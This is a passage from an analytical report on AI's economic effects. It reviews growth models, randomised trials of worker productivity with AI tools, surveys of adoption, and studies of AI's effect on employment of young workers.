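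Explosive growth might not require new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu consider an economy in which technology does not improve and people just buy more digital workers and the machines those workers use. If the country saves a fifth of its income, growth exceeds 30% a year as long as the equipment to do one person's work costs no more than about $15,000. They estimated roughly that cost from 2023 hardware prices and an estimate of how much computation a human brain performs. But a brain may perform ten times as much, and then the result would not hold at those prices. The calculation also assumes software as efficient as the brain and leaves out the cost of robots. Falling hardware prices, however, make the $15,000 threshold easier to meet.

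A more detailed version of the loop is *GATE* (2025), a simulation by the research group Epoch AI. It works in three steps:

1. Investment buys computing power and better algorithms.
2. The computing power determines which tasks AI can do and how many digital workers are available to do them.
3. Their work raises output, part of which goes back into AI.

GATE accounts for several bottlenecks, including imperfect substitution between tasks, the cost of expanding factories quickly, limits on chip efficiency, and fixed natural resources. But its users set the amount of computing power needed to automate every task, so they assume from the start that some finite amount is enough. It also doesn't distinguish manual from cognitive tasks, so it can't represent a world in which AI can do office work but not plumbing. Some of its simplifications, such as leaving out all technical progress outside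 AI, slow the growth it predicts.

It is less clear whether AI that automated only research would have the same effect. Trammell and Korinek's review of the literature found that full automation of production would dramatically raise growth in almost every model, even without automated research. Automated research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone. The reason, as Aghion and colleagues explain, is that even unlimited intelligence may add only modestly to output if physical tasks remain essential, unless it also makes those tasks much more productive.

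The loop would close fastest in AI research itself. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the simplest model, in which better algorithms let the same computers run more AI researchers, who find still better algorithms. Economists have tried to judge whether this loop would explode by checking in past data whether the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the effort put into improving them. As the paper's title indicates, limits on how much research can proceed in parallel could delay the explosion, because a thousand researchers cannot do in a day what one does in a thousand days if each step depends on the last.

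Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, connected this loop to the rest of the economy. Progress in one field, such as software, makes research in another, such as chip design, more productive, and higher output pays for more research in both. Growth explodes if these effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and only 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity, meaning unlimited growth, within six years. They found that this result holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over tasks fast enough. A later section gives the evidence on whether AI can do all of software research.

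### The share that AI never reaches

The two sides share most of their mathematics, and even their estimate of how fast ideas get harder to find. Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that they disagree mainly because of how seriously economists take weak links. More exactly, they disagree about whether machines will ever do every task (s = 1), and when. No model answers this, because s is an assumption in all of them. Jones and Tonetti tried three assumptions: people keep 3% of tasks forever, the human share shrinks endlessly without disappearing, or machines eventually do everything. If people kept 5% forever, output at an elasticity of 0.3 would rise about 3.6-fold, and growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. Jones and Tonetti guess that this rate is 0.5% a year, well below present growth.

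Past growth is a poor guide to which of these is right. In the slow version of Jones and Tonetti's model, the three futures look the same for the next 75 years. The worked example shows why. Suppose AI takes over an extra 1% of the original economy each year, at an elasticity of 0.5. Output doubles in the first fifty years, growing by 1.4% a year. It then grows by 4% a year for the next forty years and by 29% a year for the nine after that. Erdil and Besiroglu make the same point against people who expect slow automation to prevent an explosion, since automating the final tasks removes the final bottlenecks. But if AI stalls at 90%, the period of 29% growth never happens.

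Sceptics have several reasons to think that some work, most obviously physical work, will remain unautomated. Jones and Tonetti suggest that for at least several decades people will go on rewiring renovated buildings, running kindergarten classes and caring for confused dementia patients at night. Erdil and Besiroglu count slow progress in robotics among the better objections to their view, but they still think the gap between AI's first large economic effects and full automation is unlikely to last more than thirty or forty years. They base this technological forecast on how much more computing power the hardest tasks would need. A gap that long would matter, because a hundredfold rise in output spread over forty years is growth of 12% a year, which would be extraordinary but not explosive.

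Construction would also take time, even with robots. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that China has sustained growth of around 10% a year and reached about 15% in single years, so 30% growth would be only twice the best rate on record, and AI would be helping to build. But China was copying factories and power stations that already existed elsewhere, which is easier than inventing them. Erdil and Besiroglu also find that land and energy would not run out soon, since people have built on less than 2% of the habitable land. This is a good answer to the claim that the planet is too small, but it does not address how long it takes to get a power station approved and connected to the grid.

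Some steps in research are slow. A drug trial has to wait for patients to recover or relapse, and a materials test has to wait for the metal to crack. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that computers calculate quickly but people still decide which hypothesis to test. His example may not last, because choosing a hypothesis is a cognitive task that AI could learn. The drug trial is a stronger example. AI might run more trials at once, or replace some with simulations, but it cannot observe in one year whether a patient survives for five. Aghion and colleagues suggest that good ideas may also be running out, in which case AI could be much better at finding them but would still be searching the same limited supply.

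Even if AI could do everything, people might prefer to get some services from other people. People still watch human chess players, though computers have been better for decades. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, calls this demand a rounding error, comparable to tourists' spending on handmade souvenirs. But Baumol argued that a small sector can become a large one when everything else gets cheap. If 5% of spending now goes on things that must come from a person, and the elasticity is below 1, that share rises towards 100% as the rest becomes almost free.

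Erdil and Besiroglu have a better reply. They calculate that output would rise eightfold even if a quarter of all tasks were reserved for people and the elasticity of substitution between tasks were one third, assuming that displaced workers move into the human jobs. That would be 23% growth a year if it took a decade. A preference for human service limits how far output can eventually rise, but the limit is high, and a country could grow very fast before reaching it.

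Demand could also fall short in a way these models leave out. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) argues that almost all economic studies of AI focus on how much it will raise productivity, and few consider what the extra output will be for. Unlimited output of legal documents is worth little if nobody wants more of them. GATE's documentation lists the model's simple treatment of demand as a weakness. So far, people have always found new things to want as they got richer, but they have never had to do so with the economy growing 30% a year.

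The remaining reason is that people may insist on staying in charge, as the normal technology view expects. In a weak-link model, their checking of AI's work is a bottleneck, and Erdil and Besiroglu concede that if mistrust of AI kept a quarter of tasks in human hands, it could plausibly prevent explosive growth. They doubt that laws could do this for long when so much money is at stake, and note that Britain banned exports of machines and the emigration of skilled workers but failed to keep its industrial machinery from spreading abroad. However, a ban on exporting machines is easier to evade than a rule against practising medicine without a licence, at least for someone who practises openly. Rules that require a human signature have also lasted well, though they would hold back growth only as long as the person who signs actually reads the work.

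## Controlled experiments on workers using AI

Acemoglu's estimate and the bottleneck models both depend on how much faster people work when they have AI. The most reliable way to measure this is a randomised trial, in which researchers randomly choose who may use AI, or on which tasks, and then compare speed and quality. With enough people and tasks, both groups should be about equally skilled and face equally hard work, so AI is the likely cause of any large difference.

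Such trials belong to the innovation stage of Narayanan's scheme and are much less informative about diffusion, because a firm that gives AI to half its staff for a few weeks keeps the same departments, deadlines and approval procedures. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a trial at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, in which customer-service workers supervised an AI agent that handled suitable chats. The trial covered 647 workers and 680,676 chats but lasted only seventeen days, in August 2024. Alibaba began giving the system to everyone the day after the trial ended, so no group remained without it for a longer comparison.

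### Early gains in writing and customer support

*Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023) reports an experiment that two economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran in early 2023. They gave 453 marketers, consultants, managers and other professionals short writing tasks, such as a press release or a delicate email. Half could use ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, for their second task. People without it took 27 minutes on average. Those offered it took about 40% less time, and graders who did not know who had used it rated their work 18% higher.

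The weaker writers gained most, because ChatGPT did most of the writing. A third of the people offered ChatGPT submitted its first answer unedited. Those who edited its answer spent about three minutes doing so, and their grades were no better than those for ChatGPT's raw output. Noy and Zhang expected somewhat smaller gains in real jobs, since the tasks in their experiment didn't require knowledge of a particular company or precise facts.

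In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software company. A tool built on GPT-3 suggested replies, which the agents could use, edit or ignore. The company introduced the tool in stages, and the economists compared agents who had it with agents who were still waiting. Because this was not a randomised trial, the comparison is fair only if the early recipients were not already improving faster for some other reason.

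Agents with the tool resolved 15% more issues per hour (Acemoglu used an earlier figure of 14%). Less skilled and less experienced agents improved by about 30%, while the best agents got barely any faster and the quality of their work fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. Some of the improvement came from learning, because agents stayed more productive than before even when the software broke down.

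The tool seems to have taught beginners what the best agents already did. If AI helps only in this way, the gains stop once everyone works as well as the best agents. GPT-3, the model behind the tool, was not better than those agents, but a model that outperformed them would not have this limit.

### The developers who were slower with AI

Early software trials had similar results. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combined three company trials of a tool that suggests code as the developer types, with 4,867 developers in total. Those with the tool completed 26% more tasks, but the standard error was 10.3 points, so the true figure could plausibly be from 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers again gained more.

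METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested people with much more experience. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve. The developers listed 246 real tasks that needed doing, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

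| | Change in time per task when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the developers | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The developers were slower with AI but believed they had been faster. Screen recordings show that they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting the AI, waiting for it and reading its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Some said working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt quicker.

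The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, and it depends on how one averages. If AI turns a one-hour job into an hour and a half and a ten-hour job into eight hours, jobs take 15% longer on average, but the total time falls by 14%. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reanalysed METR's data and found a slowdown by both measures, 19% for the typical task and 24% in total time.

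He also calculated that AI helped on somewhere between 3% and 82% of the tasks. The range is wide because a developer does each task only once, with AI or without it, so nobody can see how long it would have taken the other way. The same average could come from small losses on almost every task, or from small gains on many tasks and large losses on a few.

### Volunteers who will not work without AI

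METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents that carry out whole programming jobs. It gathered data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part before. In February METR (2026) reported that AI had cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase). Both intervals include zero. METR warned that the data were an unreliable guide to the true effect and said it would change the trial's design.

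The main problem was that more and more developers refused to take part, because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Among those who did join, 30 to 50% kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it.

In a hypothetical example, a developer has ten jobs that each take ten hours by hand. AI saves 10% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two, so the total falls from 100 hours to 74, a saving of 26%. If the developer keeps the two jobs where AI saves the most time out of the trial, the recorded total falls from 80 hours to 72, a saving of only 10%.

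Some developers also failed to finish jobs they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran several agents at once and could not say how long any one job had taken. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common. It concluded that the true speed-up was likely larger than its estimates.

Refusing to work without a tool does not prove that the tool saves time. The Next Web wrote that "The dependency has outpaced the evidence", and the first trial had shown that developers can misjudge even the direction of the effect. METR's explanation depends on developers having some idea of which tasks AI helps with. The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found some support for this in METR's data. AI cut time by 6% overall, but by 12% on tasks that developers had expected it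 to shorten substantially. They seem to have known where AI helped, even if they overestimated how much.

METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which everyone gets the same tasks. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI, but that would probably make the refusals worse. Trials also become more expensive as AI improves, because somebody has to pay for the hours of work done without it.

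Surveys are cheaper than experiments, but they are subject to the same gap between perceived and measured speed. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. Their median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier gap, reported the smallest gains in value. Seven people claimed a tenfold gain in value on at least two questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

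### Other occupations and newer trials

Most of the careful evidence is about programming. Papers from 2026 on other occupations find that AI usually helps, but differ on whom it helps most. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and Galiani (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve, with or without an AI assistant. Everyone did better with it, and less educated people gained most. But education still affected how well people did after the assistant was taken away.

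Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, had people teach themselves a technical subject. AI again raised average performance, but the gains went mainly to people who were good at questioning a model and checking its answers. Those who were bad at this gained little or did worse, and neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who they were. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, ChatGPT could write a press release for someone who contributed nothing, but here it couldn't learn the subject for them, which may explain why the results differ.

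AI can make work faster or more pleasant without making it better. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), another Alibaba field experiment, found that AI improved how agents dealt with customers but not how well they resolved the problems. In an experiment that Lijo discusses, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a task chosen to be just beyond the model's abilities. Those with AI finished faster but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. Lijo proposes that trials report the break-even point for this kind of trade-off. If AI saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, it is worthwhile only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to fix.

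A co-author of a randomised trial of newer AI tools in legal work wrote in *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* (Insurance Thought Leadership) that lawyers, particularly highly skilled ones, had often taken longer to check AI's drafts than to write from scratch. He thinks the evidence is now starting to favour lawyers who use AI.

A few experiments give every worker AI and vary how they use it. In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), some pairs of workers had to follow a set procedure for using AI together. Only 34% of them reached the required quality within half an hour, compared with 69% of pairs without a set procedure, though time of day may account for some of the gap. The result suggests that a badly designed way of working can cancel much of AI's benefit, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that reorganisation takes trial and error.

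### From these trials to small effects

One argument sceptics draw from this evidence is Acemoglu's objection that the tasks are too easy. Lichtenberg reports that Acemoglu makes this objection to most research on AI and productivity, and Noy and Zhang said much the same about their own tasks. But trials of easy tasks don't measure the gain on hard ones, so concluding that it is small requires separate evidence.

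Fortune presented METR's first trial as a challenge to "the dominant narrative of AI driving a workplace efficiency boost". Becker and colleagues warned against generalising from it. They had chosen a setting where people have an unusually large advantage over AI, and AI slowed the developers more on the work they knew best. Few workers have spent five years on a single program with a million lines of code. The trial refutes the claim that AI speeds up everyone and gives strong reason to distrust people's reports of their own speed, but it is poor evidence about the average worker.

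The experimental evidence is also out of date. METR's first trial estimated that AI made developers 19% slower, while its second estimated that AI made the ten who returned 18% faster. The intervals overlap, so the size of the change is uncertain, but its direction fits what developers told METR. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found only 14 studies of programming productivity, published between 2022 and 2025. Publication is also slow. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the study of the GPT-3 tool in 2025, five years after GPT-3 came out.

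Varying the AI model within a single trial makes the results useful for longer than an estimate for one model. The plan for *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* was to randomly assign professionals in five occupations to sixteen groups with different AI models. This design estimates how the benefit changes from one model to the next, but it can't show whether the trend will continue.

### From faster tasks to a transformed economy

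People who expect AI to transform the economy sometimes reason that if it doubles the speed of many tasks, output will roughly double. The best test of this so far comes from software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from the same week a year earlier. Because developers chose when to adopt, this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. To reduce the bias that would arise if people adopted tools just as they were getting busy, the economists matched developers on recent activity and checked the method on coding tools without AI.

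They estimated the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| Measure of output | Level after adopting all three (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
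| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

Developers wrote seventeen times as much code and released 30% more software. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap between the two increases to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer for the whole economy. At 0.25, the formula from the previous section implies that unlimited AI in tasks making up half of costs would raise output by only 26%.

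Customers may also be a bottleneck. New apps have multiplied since mid-2025, especially in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces the economists studied. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The data also exclude software that companies write for themselves, where some of the largest gains could be.

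These results are strong evidence against assuming that faster tasks lead to proportionally greater output. They are weaker evidence against the idea that better AI will remove the bottlenecks. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10%, and agents that work alongside the developer added another 20%, so the newer tools did increase the amount of software finished. An AI system that could review code reliably would speed up one of the stages that now limit output.

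Task speeds are also misleading because people change what they do. In a note from May, METR (2026) imagines an engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day writing four documents and the other half making four changes to a program. AI then halves the time per change, and the engineer uses the time saved to make eight changes instead of four. The old day's work would now take six hours, a gain of 33%, while the new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI, a gain of 50%. The gain in value is between the two, because the extra changes were not worth making before.

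The gap becomes much wider when a task takes almost no effort with AI. People then do things they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an elaborate dashboard for a small data set, and the time "saved" is time nobody would have spent. This probably explains part of the difference between the 3x speed and the 1.4x to 2x value in METR's survey.

METR makes a related criticism of Tamkin and McCrory (2025), who estimated that Claude could raise productivity across the economy by about 17%. They found that people used Claude for tasks making up about 11% of work, measured by wages, and that it cut the time for those tasks by 80%. But a translator may save 80% of her time on the paragraphs she gives Claude and much less on the rest. Even real time savings may not increase output. In a survey of Korean workers, *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) found that AI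 cut working time by 3.8% and that people mostly took the gain as leisure on the job.

The AI Futures Project forecasts that AI will do the work without the worker. These trials cannot test that forecast, because all of them had human workers in both groups. They also cannot test Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that reorganising whole industries will take decades. That would require randomly assigning entire firms to rebuild themselves around AI and following them for years, and the models would be long out of date by the time the results came in.

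## Statistics on adoption, jobs and productivity

National statistics cover whole economies for years, while experiments cover a few hundred or a few thousand people for weeks or months. The statistics can therefore in principle capture adoption and diffusion, the stages at which Narayanan and Kapoor expect most of the delay. People also often cite them to argue that AI is not transformative, since most Americans now use AI but American employment and productivity look fairly ordinary.

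### Users and hours of use

In August 2024, when ChatGPT was less than two years old, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) reported on the first nationally representative American survey of generative AI use. Of the roughly 5,000 people surveyed, aged 18 to 64, 39.4% used it for some purpose. Among those with jobs, 28% used it at work, but only 10.6% did so every working day.

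On days when people used AI for work, 23% spent less than fifteen minutes with it and 52% spent between fifteen minutes and an hour, according to NBER's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI* (2024). Bick and colleagues estimated that AI was assisting with 0.5% to 3.5% of all American work hours, a wide range presumably because people reported their use in broad bands. If AI made those hours 25% more productive, the median result of five randomised trials, national output per hour would rise by 0.125% to 0.875%. They warned that the results of small trials might not hold across the whole economy.

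The survey is best known for comparing generative AI with the personal computer. Bick and colleagues measured adoption from each technology's first mass-market product, ChatGPT in November 2022 and the IBM PC in August 1981. After about two years, 39.5% of people used generative AI, compared with 20% who used a PC after three years, the earliest date with figures. Nearly all of this gap came from use at home. At work the rates were close, at 28% for AI after two years and 25% for the PC after three, but *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* concludes in its later journal version that AI spread faster at work too.

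The comparison with PC adoption mostly shows that AI is easy to get, since a chatbot is a free website and a PC in 1984 was an expensive machine that somebody had to buy and install. It also shows that early adoption is weak evidence of economic effects, because a quarter of American workers were using PCs about a decade before productivity growth picked up.

The same team has repeated the survey every quarter. The table uses its latest series, from The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* and Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*. (The series now puts use in the third quarter of 2024 at 44.6% instead of 39.4%, so it is safer not to mix old and new figures.)

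| Measure | Second half of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI at all | 44.6% | 61.8% |
| Workers who used it for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Share of work hours in which AI assists | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Share of work hours that AI saves | 1.6% | 2.2% |

All four measures are rising steadily, but the last two are still small. Workers estimated the time savings themselves, and METR's first trial showed that such estimates can be badly wrong.

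Other surveys give very different levels. The Federal Reserve's household survey of October 2025 found that a quarter of workers used generative AI on the job (The Washington Times, 2026). A month later, Bick's team put the share at about 41%. Their respondents belong to a paid online panel and may be keener on new software than most people. However, the team weights the answers to match official data, and it found that its early figures for ChatGPT agreed with those from a survey that recruited people at random addresses.

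### Access, frequent use and reorganisation

Figures for firms vary even more. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff note, reports Census Bureau data in which about 18% of firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025. TechInformed reports that a survey of senior managers from about the same time implies that 78% of the labour force works at a firm that has adopted it.

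Adoption can be low when measured by firm and high when measured by worker, because most firms are small and most people work for large ones. If one company with 900 employees uses AI and nine companies with ten employees each don't, only 10% of the firms have adopted AI, but 91% of the workers belong to a firm that has. Managers and workers may also mean different things by adoption. A manager may count a single licence in the marketing department, while the firm's answer may leave out a worker who uses a chatbot on his own phone.

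The 78% is close to a measure of access, since it counts everyone whose employer uses AI somewhere. Frequent use is much less common. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) showed workers a list of the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked them to mark the ones they did and the ones they used AI for. More than 20% of workers used AI in four out of five occupations, but more than 70% used it in only one out of six. No task reached 70% AI use among the people who did it. Bick and colleagues call this adoption "widespread but shallow".

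People doing nearly identical work therefore differ widely in whether they use AI. Institutional friction seems to explain some of the difference. Clerical workers use AI less than researchers expected from the content of their jobs, and Bick and colleagues suggest privacy and compliance rules as one reason, alongside modest technical skills. Workers with a lot of autonomy use it more than expected. Learning also seems to explain some of the difference, since people who have used AI for longer use it for more of their tasks. If learning is the main reason, people will use AI for more tasks even if the technology doesn't improve.

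These results also matter for Acemoglu's estimate, which starts from ratings of which tasks AI could speed up. Such ratings explain between 7% and 44% of the differences in actual use across tasks, depending on whose ratings are used, so they are a rough guide to where AI has spread so far.

No national survey measures reorganisation, the slowest stage in the historical cases, well. The nearest evidence comes from asking firms about their plans. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* reports a survey of businesses in part of the American Midwest and South. Most firms expected AI to change their staffing little or not at all in the next year. Many expected to need different skills, and firms said that AI was helping existing staff produce more. A company that had added AI to its present way of working would give these answers, and many factory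 owners in 1900 might have said the same about their first electric motor.

### The claim that 95% of corporate pilots failed

In the summer of 2025, newspapers around the world reported that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots had failed. The figure came from *The GenAI Divide*, a report by Project NANDA, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The group interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior managers at conferences, and read public accounts of about 300 AI projects.

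The 95% figure is for AI tools built or adapted for a particular business task. According to the report, 60% of organisations had looked into such tools, 20% had run a pilot, and 5% had put one into regular use with a marked effect on productivity or profit. So the 95% includes the 80% of organisations that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, 75% failed by this standard.

Even that number is very uncertain, because five per cent of 52 organisations is only two or three. If the sample had been random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 16%, and it was not random. The group also relied on what people told it about profits, often within months of a pilot, and it counted companies that had not measured an effect as having none. General chatbots did much better, with about 40% of organisations reporting that they had deployed them.

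The report supports the modest claim that few of the companies it reached could point to a profit from custom AI tools in the first half of 2025. We would expect this result in the early part of the productivity J-curve, but also if the technology were no use to these companies. Distinguishing the two explanations would require following the same companies for several years and comparing them with companies that had installed other new software, which also often disappoints at first.

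### Danish workers who use chatbots

The most careful evidence of small effects on workers comes from Denmark, where researchers can link survey answers to government records of pay and hours. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and in 2024. The workers were in eleven occupations that AI seemed likely to affect, including accounting, software development and teaching.

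Humlum and Vestergaard compared how pay and hours changed after the arrival of ChatGPT for workers who took up chatbots and for those who did not. They also compared workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use with workers whose employers did not, because people who choose to use chatbots might differ from other workers in many ways. They found no significant effect on pay or recorded hours in any of the eleven occupations studied, and their estimates ruled out an average effect larger than about 1%.

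Users said that chatbots saved them about 3% of their working time, which explains much of the result. Even if employers had passed on all of that saving, pay would have risen by only about 3%, and employers rarely pass on a full saving within two years. The study is strong evidence that chatbots had not transformed office work by 2024. It provides little evidence about tools that save much more time, and most of the workers surveyed had not yet used AI agents.

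A comparison of people with jobs can also miss a fall in hiring. If a firm responds to AI by hiring fewer beginners, the pay and hours of its current staff may not change.

### Young Americans in exposed jobs

Erik Brynjolfsson and his Stanford colleagues Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen believe they have found reduced hiring of beginners in the United States. Their data come from ADP, the country's largest payroll software provider, and the latest version covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms. They sort occupations into five equal groups by how much a language model could speed up their tasks, and track the number of workers of each age in each group.

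The headline figure in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) has changed in both size and meaning with each version. The first version, in August 2025, reported a 13% relative fall in employment for workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The November version raised this to 16%. Both figures came from a statistical model that compares groups of workers within the same firm in the same month, so that a firm's general troubles do not count as an effect of AI.

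The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) gives 19%, from a simpler calculation. For every 100 young workers that firms employed in November 2022, they employed 89 in June 2026 in the two most exposed groups of occupations and 110 in the three less exposed groups. The first figure is 19% below the second. By this measure the gap was already 15% in July 2025, so it has widened more slowly than the sequence of 13%, 16% and 19% suggests.

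Workers over 30 show no comparable gap, and employment in the most exposed group as a whole grew by about 4%. The gap arose because firms hired fewer young workers, not because young workers lost their jobs more often. Base pay hardly changed. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and a little over half of them were in the exposed occupations, so the missing jobs amount to roughly 1% of all jobs in the data. Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the figures monthly, reported that employment in July 2026 was 0.1% higher than a year earlier in highly exposed occupations and 1.1% higher in the least exposed.

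### Other explanations for the gap

Critics have proposed several other causes. Iscenko and Curto Millet, in *Looking for the Ladder* (2026), cite the rise in interest rates that began in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Lambert and Schindler, in *The Broken Ladder* (2026), find that much of the link between AI and junior hiring disappears once they account for remote work, which makes beginners harder to train. Others point to the disruption of schools and universities during the pandemic.

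Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing occupations that were alike on the suspected factor. The table shows the change in employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth, between November 2022 and June 2026. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the standard errors they reported.

| Comparison allows for | Gap in percentage points | Range |
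|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, though the measure of sensitivity to them dates from before 2020 and suits construction and manufacturing better than office work. Education explains much more. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the gap, and the rest could be due to chance.

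It isn't clear which of the two estimates is better. If something else went wrong for young graduates, such as worse schooling in the pandemic, the smaller gap is closer to the effect of AI. But AI is particularly good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so controlling for education may also remove part of AI's effect. These explanations are hard to separate because none of the least exposed occupations employs many graduates. Among occupations in which fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, however, employment of young people fell in the most exposed and grew in the least exposed. This supports AI as the cause, since problems specific to graduates cannot easily explain it.

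The decline in AI-exposed jobs also started too early for language models to have caused all of it, as Frank and colleagues show in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026). Exposed occupations did unusually well in the pandemic, when office workers could work from home, and then fell back. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept this, and estimate that the exposed group gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed up to mid-2020 and has since lost about 30. The first 13 points of the loss had reversed the pandemic gain by about November 2022, and the remaining 17 came afterwards. The end of the boom therefore explains the start of the decline better than its continuation.

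The most serious doubt is whether the pattern holds outside ADP's customers. The American Community Survey, a very large government survey, shows a gap of only 2.2 points between 2022 and 2024, with a margin of error that includes zero, while ADP's data show a gap of 13.2 points. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where both show gaps of more than 20 points. They disagree about education, health care and public administration, where the government survey shows young people's employment growing faster in exposed occupations. ADP's sample leans towards large firms, so some of the beginners missing from its data may have found work at small or new ones. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may also account for part of the difference.

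The November 2025 figure of 16% is the least secure of the three. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, say that after they improved their data processing, the estimates that allow for firms' overall hiring became more sensitive to technical choices. They say this raises "legitimate questions" about how much AI caused. It is therefore wrong to treat the 16% as the careful number and the 19% as its update.

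Their evidence about how AI could cause the decline is suggestive. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where people hand whole tasks to Anthropic's Claude, and did not fall in the same way where people mostly use it for help. However, this division of occupations is based on chat logs, and Bick and colleagues found that occupations are hard to identify from such logs, because a request to edit a document could come from a lawyer or a nurse. Over 15% of ChatGPT conversations involve editing written material, which is an official task for only 2.4% of workers.

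Other American researchers have found similar patterns. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger used résumés and job advertisements to find a decline in junior employment, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026). A Census Bureau paper by Tucker finds roughly the same pattern by age and industry in government records. AI has probably reduced the hiring of beginners in some office jobs, but the national reduction could be well below 19%.

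The Danish and American results conflict less than the headlines about them suggest. The Danish results cover pay and hours among people at work, up to 2024, while the American results mostly cover hiring, up to 2026. Both show little change in the pay of people who have jobs. The American results count against the view that AI will have no labour-market effect for decades, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not make that claim. Nor are they evidence that AI is replacing workers generally, since experienced people in the same occupations have kept their jobs.

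### Output per hour

Productivity growth would be a better sign of a transformed economy than job losses, which can have many causes. In November 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* that American output per hour had risen 2.1% over the year to the third quarter. The bureau revised this to 2.4% on 8 December in *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

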